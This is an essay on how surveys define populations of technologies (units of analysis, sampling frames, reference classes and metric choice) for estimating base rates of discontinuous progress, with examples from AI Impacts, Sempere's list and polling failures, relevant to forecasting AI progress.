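# Defining populations of technologies: units of analysis, sampling frames and inclusion rules

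## Why does a claim about "most technologies" need a defined population?

A base rate is the share of cases in a group that have a given outcome. Forecasters use base rates as starting estimates. To guess how a new technology will develop, they first look at how often earlier technologies spread, failed or improved abruptly, and only then consider what is specific to the new one. Nobody keeps a complete register of technologies, so researchers have assembled their cases from encyclopedias, patent files, existing collections of cost data and suggestions from acquaintances. They also disagree about what counts as one technology. People often repeat the resulting numbers without saying how the cases were chosen or what was counted as a technology.

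One such claim is that about a third of technologies see a sudden jump in progress. It goes back to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a project by the research group AI Impacts, which wanted to know whether AI is likely to advance abruptly. The project found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it examined. A discontinuity is progress that arrives at least ten years earlier than the previous trend implied. It is large if it is at least a hundred years, and robust if a researcher judged the jump a clear break from a well-formed trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of growth in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

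The unit of analysis is whatever a surveyor counts as one case. AI Impacts counted trends, so its "third" is a third of trends. A trend is the record over time of one metric, the quantity a surveyor uses to track a technology, such as pounds of cotton cleaned of seed per worker per day. The tallest building and the tallest freestanding structure are therefore two cases in the AI Impacts survey, though most people would class both as construction.

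The population is every case that the claim is about, whether or not anyone has recorded it. For "a third of technologies" it would have to include, say, a loom attachment that a few workshops used for a decade and then forgot. Since nobody can draw cases directly from a population like that, surveyors work from a sampling frame, the list or source that supplies the cases. AI Impacts' frame was a set of around ninety suggestions, as its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. The inclusion rule is the test a candidate must pass to enter the survey, and AI Impacts favoured metrics that looked likely to contain a jump and had clear, easily available data. A forecaster who wants to apply the result to something new has to choose a reference class, the population they consider comparable to the new case, for example by treating AI as a branch of software.

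Changing only the unit of analysis can change the answer a lot. When AI Impacts used the same records to ask how often a new data point was a large, robust discontinuity, it got 1.4% on average. Its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the group had finished its investigation, describes the base rate of large discontinuities for all technologies as "extremely low". This is mostly consistent with the later figure of "a third", because the page is about how rarely any particular advance produces a jump, while the later figure is about how often a trend, sometimes followed over centuries, contains at least one.

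Neither figure is a rate for technologies. AI Impacts describes its trend figure as at best an upper limit for trends in general, because it looked for trends that might jump. But one technology can have a dozen metrics, and if a jump in any of them counts as a jump in the technology, the share of technologies that jump could be higher than the share of trends. It's hard to say whether this effect is bigger than the bias from selecting promising cases without first deciding what a technology is.

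### Why more cases do not repair a bad list

The AI Impacts survey covered only 38 trends. If they had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error around 32% would be about 15 percentage points in either direction. With 3,800 trends, it would be about 1.5 points. This is sampling error, which arises from the chance selection of cases. It can be severe in small surveys, and adding cases reduces it. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case selection techniques in case study research*, warn against choosing a very small sample completely at random. For example, if a third of the technologies in a population jump, a random sample of five will contain no jumps about one time in eight.

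Frame error comes from a mismatch between the list and the population. Survey researchers usually call it coverage error. *Coverage error*, a University of Michigan glossary entry, gives four causes: the list omits units in the population, includes units outside it, has several entries for one unit, or has one entry for several units. A list of technologies can easily have all four problems at once. It might omit a forgotten loom attachment, include a scientific discovery that nobody ever used to build anything, list "radio" and "wireless" separately, and use the single entry "robotics" for several technologies. Drawing more names from the same list doesn't correct these errors.

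The textbook illustration is a 1936 opinion poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which mailed ballots to 10 million people, taking their names mostly from telephone directories and car registration records. The 2.4 million ballots returned pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt beat him in a landslide. Bit by Bit's *3.3.1 Representation*, a section of a textbook on social research, notes that the poll had no sampling error, since the magazine wrote to everyone on its list. But the people on the list were wealthier than voters at large and leaned towards Landon. Coding every entry in an encyclopedia of inventions likewise eliminates sampling error but does not reduce frame error, the mismatch between the list and the population it is meant to represent.

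Nonresponse was another fault in the poll. Only 24% of those who received a ballot returned it, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. How much of the error came from the list is disputed, and *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* questions the usual explanation about telephone and car owners. The dispute matters here because a study of technologies can also lose cases that are on its list. AI Impacts left many suggestions out of its investigation because it had found no relevant data on them, and a better list would not have brought them in.

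In a more recent example with better measurements, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine with the official count. One survey recruited active Facebook users and had about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. It could reach only the roughly 81% of listed households for which the bureau had an email address or mobile number. The third survey had about 1,000 respondents per wave, recruited them through postal addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. It was off by about 4 points. At one stage the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of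 ten people would have been, even though its margin of error was too small to see on a chart.

Not all of that error came from the frames, since the comparison combines the effects of who was on the list, whom the surveyors picked and who answered. Still, it shows that a few hundred thousand cases do not guarantee a roughly correct result.

A skewed sample can distort comparisons within it as well as the overall level, so a survey of technologies might not reliably show even that, say, weapons jump more often than vehicles. Bradley and colleagues checked a similar kind of comparison, the ranking of US states by vaccine uptake. In March 2021 the rankings from the two big surveys barely agreed with the official ranking, but by May they agreed fairly well. It took an official count to find out when the surveys' rankings were reliable, and technology has no such count. A surveyor of technologies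 can see that the frame is lopsided and make an educated guess about the direction of the error, but usually can't measure its size.

### How cases go missing

A survey can miss cases for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Suppose a surveyor wants to know what share of early cotton gins failed commercially. If the makers of successful gins published output figures and the makers of failed ones mostly didn't, the survey has documentation bias, because the failures left poorer records even though they may appear on a list. More archival research might help. If the surveyor starts from gins in museums, or from firms that still exist, the survey has survivorship bias, because a case had to pass some test of success to remain visible. It is then better to use a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the entries to an exhibition. If the surveyor asks colleagues to name gins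 that flopped, that is deliberate selection on the outcome. Archival research can't correct this, but the surveyor can stop choosing cases that way.

Survivorship bias has come up in the debate about AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has cited the myth of Prometheus to argue that people habitually panic about new technology, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has listed past warnings to make a similar point. The forum post *AI risk and survivorship bias* objects to both arguments. Whether or not their conclusion is right, people can only compile a list of past feared technologies if humanity survived all of them.

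The best-known treatment of selection on the outcome comes from political science. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested the theory that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all had fast growth and a controlled workforce, and concluded that the control contributed to the growth. Geddes scored developing countries in general from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, the slope was slightly negative, and slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes noted that so simple a test could not refute the theory, only remove the apparent support for it.

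In her example, repression and growth did go together among East Asian countries alone. A specialist in the region could have picked those countries by geography, with no thought of growth, and still have selected them by outcome, because East Asia grew unusually fast. Someone surveying technologies can make the same mistake by picking only devices with long, clean data series, if people tend to keep such series for devices that worked.

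AI Impacts selected cases that were suspected of being jumps, which is milder than selecting only confirmed ones. If it had included only confirmed jumps, its rate would have been 100% and nobody would have taken it for a base rate. Because many of the suspected cases turned out not to be jumps, the result looks like an ordinary frequency, which I suspect is partly why people quote it as one.

Whether a set of cases is biased depends on the intended comparison, which Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, treat as crucial to judging bias within a study. The 38 trends are a poor guide to technology in general, but a much better guide to how often a suspected jump is confirmed once somebody collects the data.

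### One new case, many classes

Even with a perfect survey, a forecaster would have to choose which base rate to use, because a new case belongs to many populations and their base rates differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that versions of it arise under all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency in a group.

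AI Impacts' case studies show how much a conclusion can depend on which technologies are counted. Someone who sees a future AI system as another step in software might look at the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which contain no discontinuity of more than ten years. Someone who expects AI to resemble nuclear weapons will find a discontinuity of roughly 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Both use real data honestly, but they disagree about which past cases resemble AI, and counting discontinuities cannot settle that by itself.

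The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* complains that one can nearly always find a class that gives the desired answer. Presenting several classes together is a partial defence. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for the risk of catastrophe from AI more capable than humans, while granting that such a system would in a real sense be unprecedented. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual, which is the situation of anyone forecasting the arrival of one new technology.

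### From hand-picked precedents to surveys

People argued about AI from past technologies long before anyone surveyed those precedents. *Against most AI risk analogies* complains that they frequently choose analogies selectively, for the picture each one evokes. Nuclear weapons suggest one future and spreadsheets another, and an audience that hears only one of them cannot tell whether it is typical. A survey is meant to help by making the surveyor choose a list and a rule first, then report every case that meets the rule, including the unremarkable ones. AI Impacts hoped that the prevalence of past jumps in technological progress could serve as a baseline for expectations about AI, which people could then adjust for whatever is special about it.

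A claim about "most technologies" depends on which technologies are counted. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, which drew lessons for AI from past technologies, objected that many of its examples came from the discontinuities project, and that computers, guns and cell phones had developed without discontinuities. The commenter also suggested that AI might be more like big ships or buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons. The first objection is about the sampling frame and the second is about the reference class, so answering one would not answer the other.

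AI Impacts wanted to learn roughly how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to occur, and an informal search is a sensible method for that. It did not set out to measure a frequency within what it called a "well-specified reference class", so a reader who treats its results as a rate is misreading them.

Anyone who wants to estimate a rate must still decide which cases to count. Geddes considered identifying the universe of cases and finding measures crucial to testing a hypothesis, and her own test shows how much judgment the first task requires. She excluded communist countries because the theory was about capitalist and mixed economies. She also excluded very small countries, high-income oil exporters and countries with long civil wars because those features could affect growth for unrelated reasons. She gave a reason for each exclusion, so critics can challenge it. When she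 narrowed the test to the more advanced developing countries, she found a hint of a curved relationship, with the fastest growth accompanying moderate repression, but it faded markedly when she moved the cut-off to include a few more countries.

People who survey technologies face the same sort of decisions and a few more, such as how far back to follow a trend and what shape to assume it has. AI Impacts found no discontinuities of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated the whole history as one straight line, but found four when it split the history into several lines.

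## What counts as one technology?

Surveyors have to decide which devices belong in a record before they can decide how far back to follow it. A hot-air balloon and a jet airliner might be two stages of one technology called aviation, or two technologies with little in common. The choice affects how many cases a survey has, how old each case is and how many contain a sudden jump.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) point out in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that past research has worked at very different scales. Historians have studied single inventions such as the transistor, while economists who model growth have often treated all technology as one unit. Calculating a base rate requires a unit between these two, because there is no share to calculate if all technology is one case, and most cases will be minor if every patented improvement counts as one.

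### Rival definitions

Giovanni Dosi proposed in 1982 that a technology combines know-how, methods, processes and experience with the devices that embody them. On this view, the skills of the people who build jet engines are as much a part of the technology as the engines. Cimoli and Dosi likewise represent technologies by the problem-solving procedures they involve. This approach helps distinguish two technologies, since one can ask whether engineers who work on one could solve the problems of the other. It helps less with counting them, because know-how has no natural units and neighbouring fields share a lot of it.

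The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, defined a technology as a means to a purpose that exploits some effect, and described invention as linking a purpose with an effect that can satisfy it. His examples include radar, the turbojet and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Researchers could therefore count two devices as different technologies if they serve different purposes or exploit different effects.

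The problem with this definition is its breadth. In an interview with strategy+business, Arthur accepted shoelaces, traffic lights, tax laws and university administrations as means to purposes. Aronson (2010), in a review of Arthur's later book, notes that each component of a technology is itself a technology in miniature. An airliner is a technology, and so are its engine and each turbine blade. Someone could therefore apply the definition correctly and count an airliner as one technology or as several thousand.

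In 2016, Magee and colleagues drew on Dosi and Arthur to define a technology domain as the set of artifacts that perform one generic function using one recognizable body of knowledge. They wanted to avoid the confusion around the word "technology", and their definition is easier to turn into a list. Singh and colleagues have since used it to sort 97% of US patents into 1,757 domains. Each domain contains the patents that belong to both a class in one patent classification and a class in another.

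The list still depends on some arbitrary choices. Singh and colleagues ignored overlaps with fewer than 100 patents, and found a slightly different set of domains when they used the classes each patent had when it was granted. *Can knowledge reclassification accelerate technological innovation?* (2025) calls patent classes an ideal empirical definition of individual technologies, despite some limitations, but patent offices keep adding and deleting classes. Other lists are much finer, such as the hierarchy of 23,544 "technology-adjacent entities" in *Cosmos 1.0* (Gong, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025).

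People who study costs often use a more practical test based on whether buyers are still getting the same thing. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. They accepted a data series only if the functional unit, the unit of product whose cost they tracked, stayed the same throughout. Under this rule, aluminium can remain one case even if smelters replace their whole process, because the unit is still a tonne of aluminium. Under Dosi's definition, a new process could make it a different technology.

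### Aviation, the transistor and AI

Whether aviation counts as one technology depends on the definition. Under Arthur's definition, balloons and aeroplanes are separate technologies because they exploit different effects: balloons float, while aeroplanes get lift from air moving over a wing. The turbojet, one of his own examples, is another separate technology. Dosi's definition separates balloons from aeroplanes in much the same way, because the know-how for one is of limited use for the other. Technology domains would probably also separate aircraft from engines, because carrying passengers and propelling something are different functions. A functional unit such as the passenger-kilometre would put propeller and jet airliners in one series but leave out fighter aircraft.

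These choices affect how old a technology is taken to be. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, recorded his judgments of whether 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list had seen sudden jumps. He dated the start of aviation to 630 BC and its first big jump to 1902, with the Wright brothers, a wait of 2,532 years. Starting with the balloon flights of 1783 would have cut the wait to 119 years. The two starting dates give very different estimates of the yearly chance of a jump.

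The transistor seems easier because it is a recognizable device. Its purpose is to amplify or switch an electrical signal, but vacuum tubes did that too. Sempere noted that he was unsure of the concept's boundaries. Arthur's definition separates transistors from tubes by the effect they exploit. Applied strictly, it also separates the early bipolar transistor from the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible, because the two control current in different ways. A technology domain could reasonably group both types as semiconductor switches.

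Nagy and colleagues used a single long series for transistors, with one transistor as the functional unit. They conceded that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from one that people once bought as a separate component. Their collection also has a series for DRAM, a kind of computer memory built from transistors, so a survey that counts both series as cases partly counts the same progress twice.

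AI is the hardest of the three to classify. The name refers to the goal of making machines do things that otherwise take intelligence, which researchers have pursued with very different methods. Dosi's definition would separate expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand, from neural networks, which learn from data. Under Arthur's definition, AI is not one technology, because a chess program and a translation program serve different purposes. It is closer to what he called a domain, a system of technologies such as digital or electronic technology. *An -ology of technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his description of domains as "worlds entered for what can be accomplished there". Arthur's domains are far wider than what Magee and colleagues call technology domains.

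Splitting AI into technology domains by function made sense while each task had its own software. A large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions using one body of knowledge. A surveyor would have to list it several times or define its function so loosely, such as "processing text", that much of computing would qualify. A functional unit, such as a thousand words of output, is easy to name, but it has the same problem as the transistor, to a worse degree, because the price of a thousand words could fall smoothly while their usefulness changed abruptly.

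### Why not just list inventions?

A list of single inventions avoids some of these problems, because each entry has a name and usually a date. Researchers have compiled several, including a University of Sussex survey of significant innovations. Singh and colleagues object that such lists take a lot of expert labour, are hard to complete and tend to overstate the importance of single inventions, because much progress comes from a series of inventions.

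The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, would probably be one entry on a list of inventions, dated 1903. But the brothers' first glider, in 1900, had only about half the lift they expected, and the next year's was worse. They then built a wind tunnel, tested 200 wing designs and flew a much better glider hundreds of times in 1902, before they had a powered aircraft. This was still fast progress, and Sempere counted it as a big jump. But the entry would present several years of work as one machine and leave out the people whose experiments the Wrights had started from.

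This biases a base rate towards jumps. If someone plots only the inventions famous enough to be listed, all the improvement since the previous famous invention appears at the date of the next one, so steady progress looks like a series of jumps. This could easily happen with the steam engine. Sempere thought that Newcomen's engine had combined existing elements and that Watt's improvements seemed dramatic, but he was unsure how much better each type was than the last, which a list of only Newcomen and Watt could not show.

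### Lumping and splitting

Suppose that each technology has a 5% chance of a big jump at some point in its history, and that a surveyor lumps ten of them into one category. Each has a 95% chance of no jump. If they are independent, the chance that none of the ten jumps is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The category therefore has a 40% chance of containing at least one jump. For k component technologies that each have chance p, the formula is:

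chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 5% of components jump, independently of one another, and a category counts as jumping if any of its components does. Then 14% of categories with three components will jump, and 92% of those with fifty. From the same history, a surveyor who counts categories of ten components will report that 40% of technologies jump, while one who counts components will report 5%.

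A surveyor can also use the formula to calculate the rate per component from the rate per category. If 24% of categories contain a jump, the rate per component is about 2.7% when each category has ten components and about 8.7% when each has three. The definitions above don't settle how many components a category has, so a surveyor can't simply convert one rate into the other.

The formula assumes that jumps are independent, meaning that a jump in one component doesn't change the probability of a jump in another. That is doubtful for technologies, since they share parts, ideas and funding. Sempere dated two related jumps to 1957, one in the price of radios when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and one in transistors themselves with the MOSFET. He also thought that radar had developed extremely fast because of the Second World War, when governments were also spending heavily on rockets and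 nuclear weapons.

If the ten components always jump together, the category's chance of containing a jump is only 5%. If no two can ever both jump, perhaps because the first success draws away all the money, it is 50%. Without an assumption about dependence, we can only say that the chance lies between these figures. In a less extreme case, half of all categories are stagnant, with no chance of a jump, while every component in the other half has a 10% chance. The average component still has a 5% chance, but only 33% of categories would contain a jump. Because shared causes are common, the simple formula probably exaggerates the effect of lumping more often than it understates it.

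Splitting one technology into several enlarges the denominator, and it can also turn a jump into the start of a new technology. The MOSFET's arrival may be a sudden improvement in the history of the transistor, but if the MOSFET is a separate technology, there was no earlier trend for it to depart from. Sempere noted whether each jump came at the start of the technology, and three of his twelve big jumps did: nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction. AI Impacts could measure a discontinuity for nuclear weapons only because it treated them as explosives, which already had a long record.

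A list can also lump and split technologies at the same time. Sempere's list has separate entries for the automobile, the diesel car and the internal combustion engine. In his main table, the automobile has a big discontinuity, the diesel car a medium one and the engine probably none. If the three were merged, the share with a big discontinuity would rise from one in three to one in one. He called the diesel car a "half-way category error", since the diesel engine would have been a more natural subject.

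### Do broad categories jump more often?

If lumping matters as much as the formula suggests, broad categories should contain jumps more often than narrow ones. Sempere checked this after a researcher at AI Impacts objected to his main result, that 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) had seen a big discontinuity. The researcher pointed out that the entries ranged from broad ones, such as robotics, to narrow ones, such as condoms. Because a broad category holds many technologies, most broad categories might contain a discontinuity even if discontinuities were very rare. In that case, the rate for a single technology would be substantially lower than 24%.

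Sempere replied that broad fields may also attract more talent and money than narrow ones, and may be harder to improve by the same proportion, since it is probably easier to make candles 1% better than aviation. A broad field has more places where a breakthrough could happen, but each breakthrough does less for the field as a whole. He then divided his list by whether each entry had more than one broad subcategory, and whether it felt broad to him.

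| Sempere's grouping | Big | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (21 technologies) | 5 (24%) | 6 (29%) | 3 (14%) | 7 (33%) |
| Narrower (29 technologies) | 7 (24%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (28%) | 11 (38%) |

The breakdown swaps the sizes that Sempere's main table gives for the transistor and the diesel car, but this doesn't change the totals because both are in the narrower group. Sempere saw no effect for big discontinuities and a noticeable difference for medium ones. He called this somewhat consistent with the researcher's hypothesis.

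Fifty cases are weak evidence even for that. The difference in medium discontinuities is six cases against three. If breadth made no difference and the "broad" labels were assigned at random, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven.

The identical 24% rates for big discontinuities are only weak evidence against the researcher, because the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 24 percentage points in either direction. Suppose each broad field consisted of three independent narrow ones. If the true narrow rate is 24%, the formula gives 56% for broad fields, or about twelve of the 21, but Sempere found only five. However, seven big discontinuities in 29 narrow cases are also compatible with a true rate of 12%. The formula then gives 32%, or about seven broad fields, and finding five would be unsurprising.

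The rates depend on how a few borderline technologies are grouped. Sempere put rockets in the narrower group, although he noted that the category included both fire arrows and space rockets. If rockets and spaceflight move to the broad group, the rates of big discontinuities become 30% for broad fields and 19% for narrower ones. If instead only aluminium, a single metal, moves to the narrower group, the rates become 20% for broad fields and 27% for narrower ones. Sempere also grouped the technologies after judging the sizes of the jumps, so knowing the results could have influenced how he classified the borderline cases.

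A larger sample would fix only part of this, because the comparison and the formula count different things. The formula counts a category if anything inside it jumps. Sempere was mostly asking whether there had been a jump that mattered to the technology named in the entry. A machine that made candles much cheaper could count as a jump in candle making but matter little to the history of lighting. To test the formula properly, someone would have to divide broad fields into components by a fixed rule and apply the same threshold to every component.

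The AI Impacts researcher thought AI should plausibly be treated as one of the broad categories, since Sempere's jumps were mostly advances that had substantially changed a field. But the researcher wasn't sure this was right for AI safety, where a jump in diagnosing cancer seems harmless and a jump in predicting geopolitics more worrying. Someone worried about one particular ability needs a rate for narrow technologies, while someone worried about a jump in any of ten abilities needs to combine ten probabilities and can't assume they are independent, because a single language model may supply all ten abilities.

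## Which measure should stand for a technology?

A surveyor who has decided what counts as one technology still has to choose what to measure about it. Even for the cotton gin, which does the simple job of removing seeds from cotton so that people can use the fibre, AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new gin might improve. Four are about output: cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per day by users, cotton ginned per worker per day, and a version adjusted for the quality of both the cotton and the worker. The other four are the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries to workers, the prevalence of gins and the value of cotton.

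One of these measures can easily improve while another stays the same or gets worse. A bigger gin that needs more people to run it raises output per day but perhaps not output per worker, and a faster gin that tears the fibres might raise output and lower quality. The eight measures are also not fully specific, because a surveyor would still have to say how they obtained the figure, for instance from a claim in a source that they could find within a day of searching online.

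AI Impacts estimated that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin was a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, although the figures for earlier gins are doubtful. It tentatively doubted that the gin was a large discontinuity in cost per value of cotton ginned, but thought it might have been a moderate one (10 to 100 years). Whether the gin counts as a discontinuity therefore depends on the metric chosen.

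Anyone who wants to find a jump can invent a metric that has one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries from one grocery store to one street, over the period when a household there discovered the store's low prices. It tried to avoid contrived metrics like this, metrics that nobody cares about, and near-copies of metrics it already knew had jumped.

### Calculating a discontinuity

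The calculation itself is short:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since last value

In the earlier example, a quantity had been growing by two units a year before a device took it from 600 units to 800 in five years. The device was therefore 200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years early, which is a moderate discontinuity. If it had reached 810 units in the same time, it would have been 100 years early, which is a large one.

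Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, it measures how early progress came rather than how suddenly. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one day, its discontinuity is zero, though most people would call that a jump.

The difficult part is estimating the past rate of progress, such as "two units a year". AI Impacts needs at least two earlier data points to compare a new one with a trend. It then chooses a stretch of the record and calculates the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch. So a researcher has to choose a starting date and decide whether the trend is linear (adding the same amount each year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage each year).

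To see how much this matters, suppose that the quantity had stood at 400 units a century before the last record, crept up to 500 over ninety years and then climbed to 600 in ten. The same device, at 800 units, is then early by very different amounts:

| Stretch of past progress | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| Whole century | 95 years | 66 years |
| Last ten years | 15 years | 11 years |

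AI Impacts had rules of thumb for such cases. It treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, leaned towards exponential when the shape was ambiguous, and didn't usually search for better-fitting curves. When progress sped up, it generally waited for two fast points in a row before starting a new trend, so here it would probably have kept the century-long average. These rules seem sensible, but the researchers still had to judge by eye what fitted.

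Many of the past trends were still too unclear for the number to mean much. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years but judged only 20 of them robust. Of the 39 large ones, it judged 14 robust.

### Ships, bombs and ocean crossings

The British steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The proxy was reasonable, since the world's largest ship three years earlier was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend.

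But the size of navy ships had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether one measures tonnage or displacement, and the 17 smaller discontinuities in the navy's own record disappear. It's not obvious that the hyperbola is the better choice. It fits the past more closely, but it implied that ships of unlimited size would be afloat by about 1870, and it seems to have taken some forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern*. The hyperbola also couldn't have shown a discontinuity much larger than 11 or 13 years, because it reached infinity about that many years after she was built.

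For nuclear weapons, the finding depends on the metric rather than the curve. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which produced the discontinuity of some 7,000 years. AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence was weak. Either metric could be the right one, depending on the purpose. Weight matters to an air force that wants to destroy a city with a single aircraft, which can carry only so much, while cost matters to a government that wants the most destruction from a fixed budget.

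The speed record for crossing the Atlantic contains a much larger jump than the record for airspeed in general. Ships held the Atlantic record until 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight at about 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of 351 years in the speed of delivering a military payload across the ocean. Its series of airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 has only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year one in 1956.

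The difference comes from range. An aeroplane's speed could not count towards the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners were averaging by about 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been six years ahead of the trend for ships, too small a lead to stand out. But aeroplanes got faster for another sixteen years before one had enough range to cross, so all that improvement entered the record at once.

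Somebody tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted this jump. The same is true of the next big discontinuity in the military series, one of around 500 years, which came with the intercontinental missile of 1957. A missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Forecasters may therefore be able to foresee a jump in one metric from smooth trends in others.

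Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity can also depend on details of the metric's definition. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message, which AI Impacts defined as 140 characters. But the cable carried about six words an hour, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. If the metric had been the time to send a newspaper, the cable would not have counted as progress.

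### Features jump more than performance does

To look for a pattern, AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. It used "feature" for a metric that is desirable but far from the whole purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship, and "performance proxy" for one that comes closer, such as cotton ginned per person per day. AI Impacts also separated products, which people use, from technical quantities such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

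| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 (81%) |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 (50%) |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 (33%) |
| Other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 (13%) |

The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the 22 other metrics. Large discontinuities averaged 2.0 per product feature and 0.3 per other metric.

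One plausible explanation is that builders can push a single feature a long way if they sacrifice the others. The *Great Eastern* was enormous, but it apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, a 227-year discontinuity in altitude. Its payload was small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. These sacrifices would have lowered their scores on a metric closer to the purpose of ships or guns.

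The difference between 4.6 and 0.7 is less reliable than it looks because many of the product features overlap. By a rough count from AI Impacts' list, four series on the heights of structures account for about 25 of the 73 discontinuities, and two early Egyptian pyramids each count in three of those series. Another 17 come from the tonnage and displacement of the same navy ships. Without these six series, the product features still average about three discontinuities each, so the overlap doesn't explain the whole difference.

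Length of record is harder to rule out as an explanation. The series on structures go back more than four thousand years, while the one on chess programs covers 34, and a longer record has more room for jumps. The gap is smaller for the share of trends with at least one discontinuity, 81% against 32%, though length could inflate that too. People had also suggested many of the cases because they looked abrupt, and a record-breaking tower probably comes to mind more easily than a sudden improvement in something less visible. Still, a survey made up mostly of sizes, heights and speeds seems likely to find more jumps than one that tracks how well technologies do their jobs.

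### Choosing one metric by rule

A surveyor can limit this freedom by fixing a rule for choosing metrics before looking at the data. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covers 26 technologies in six markets and uses one metric per market, the attribute that mattered most to consumers. For outdoor lighting this was lumens per watt, for desktop printers dots per square inch, and for car batteries watt-hours per kilogram. The paper records the best product on sale at each date, which excludes laboratory prototypes.

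The rule makes it harder to pick a metric just because it shows a jump, but what consumers value can change. Sood and colleagues describe such a change in the monitor market, one of those they studied. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution, and then liquid-crystal monitors offered compactness. A survey that scores both on pixels per square inch leaves out much of what was new about liquid-crystal monitors. Sood and colleagues also count any improvement, however small, as a "step", so a technology could take dozens of steps without a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

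A rule that picks a different metric for each market is not much help for comparing beer with transistors. Nagy and colleagues pooled 62 technologies, including those two. They thought no single number could capture the performance of even one technology, since one car may be faster and another cheaper. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it can describe many different technologies. The adjustment is necessary because general price rises hide progress. If a product's price stays at $10 for twenty years while other prices rise by 3% a year, its real cost falls by about 45%, but the unadjusted series is flat.

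Unit cost works well for refined sugar, since a tonne now is much like a tonne fifty years ago. It works less well when the unit changes, as the transistor did. Suppose a new lamp sells at the old price but gives four times as much light and lasts twice as long. The cost per lamp is unchanged, but the purchase cost of a given amount of light has fallen by seven-eighths, so a survey of unit costs would not show a large improvement. Unit costs can also overstate improvement, if makers cut the cost of each unit by making it worse.

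Costs also change for reasons that have little to do with technology. Nagy and colleagues note that solar power became more expensive shortly before their data ended in 2009, partly because materials did. They argue that such a crude measure only makes forecasting harder, so the regularities they found are more surprising. This defence is fair for a study of forecasting but not for a count of jumps, because a crude measure can hide real jumps and create false ones.

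### How long a task can an AI model do?

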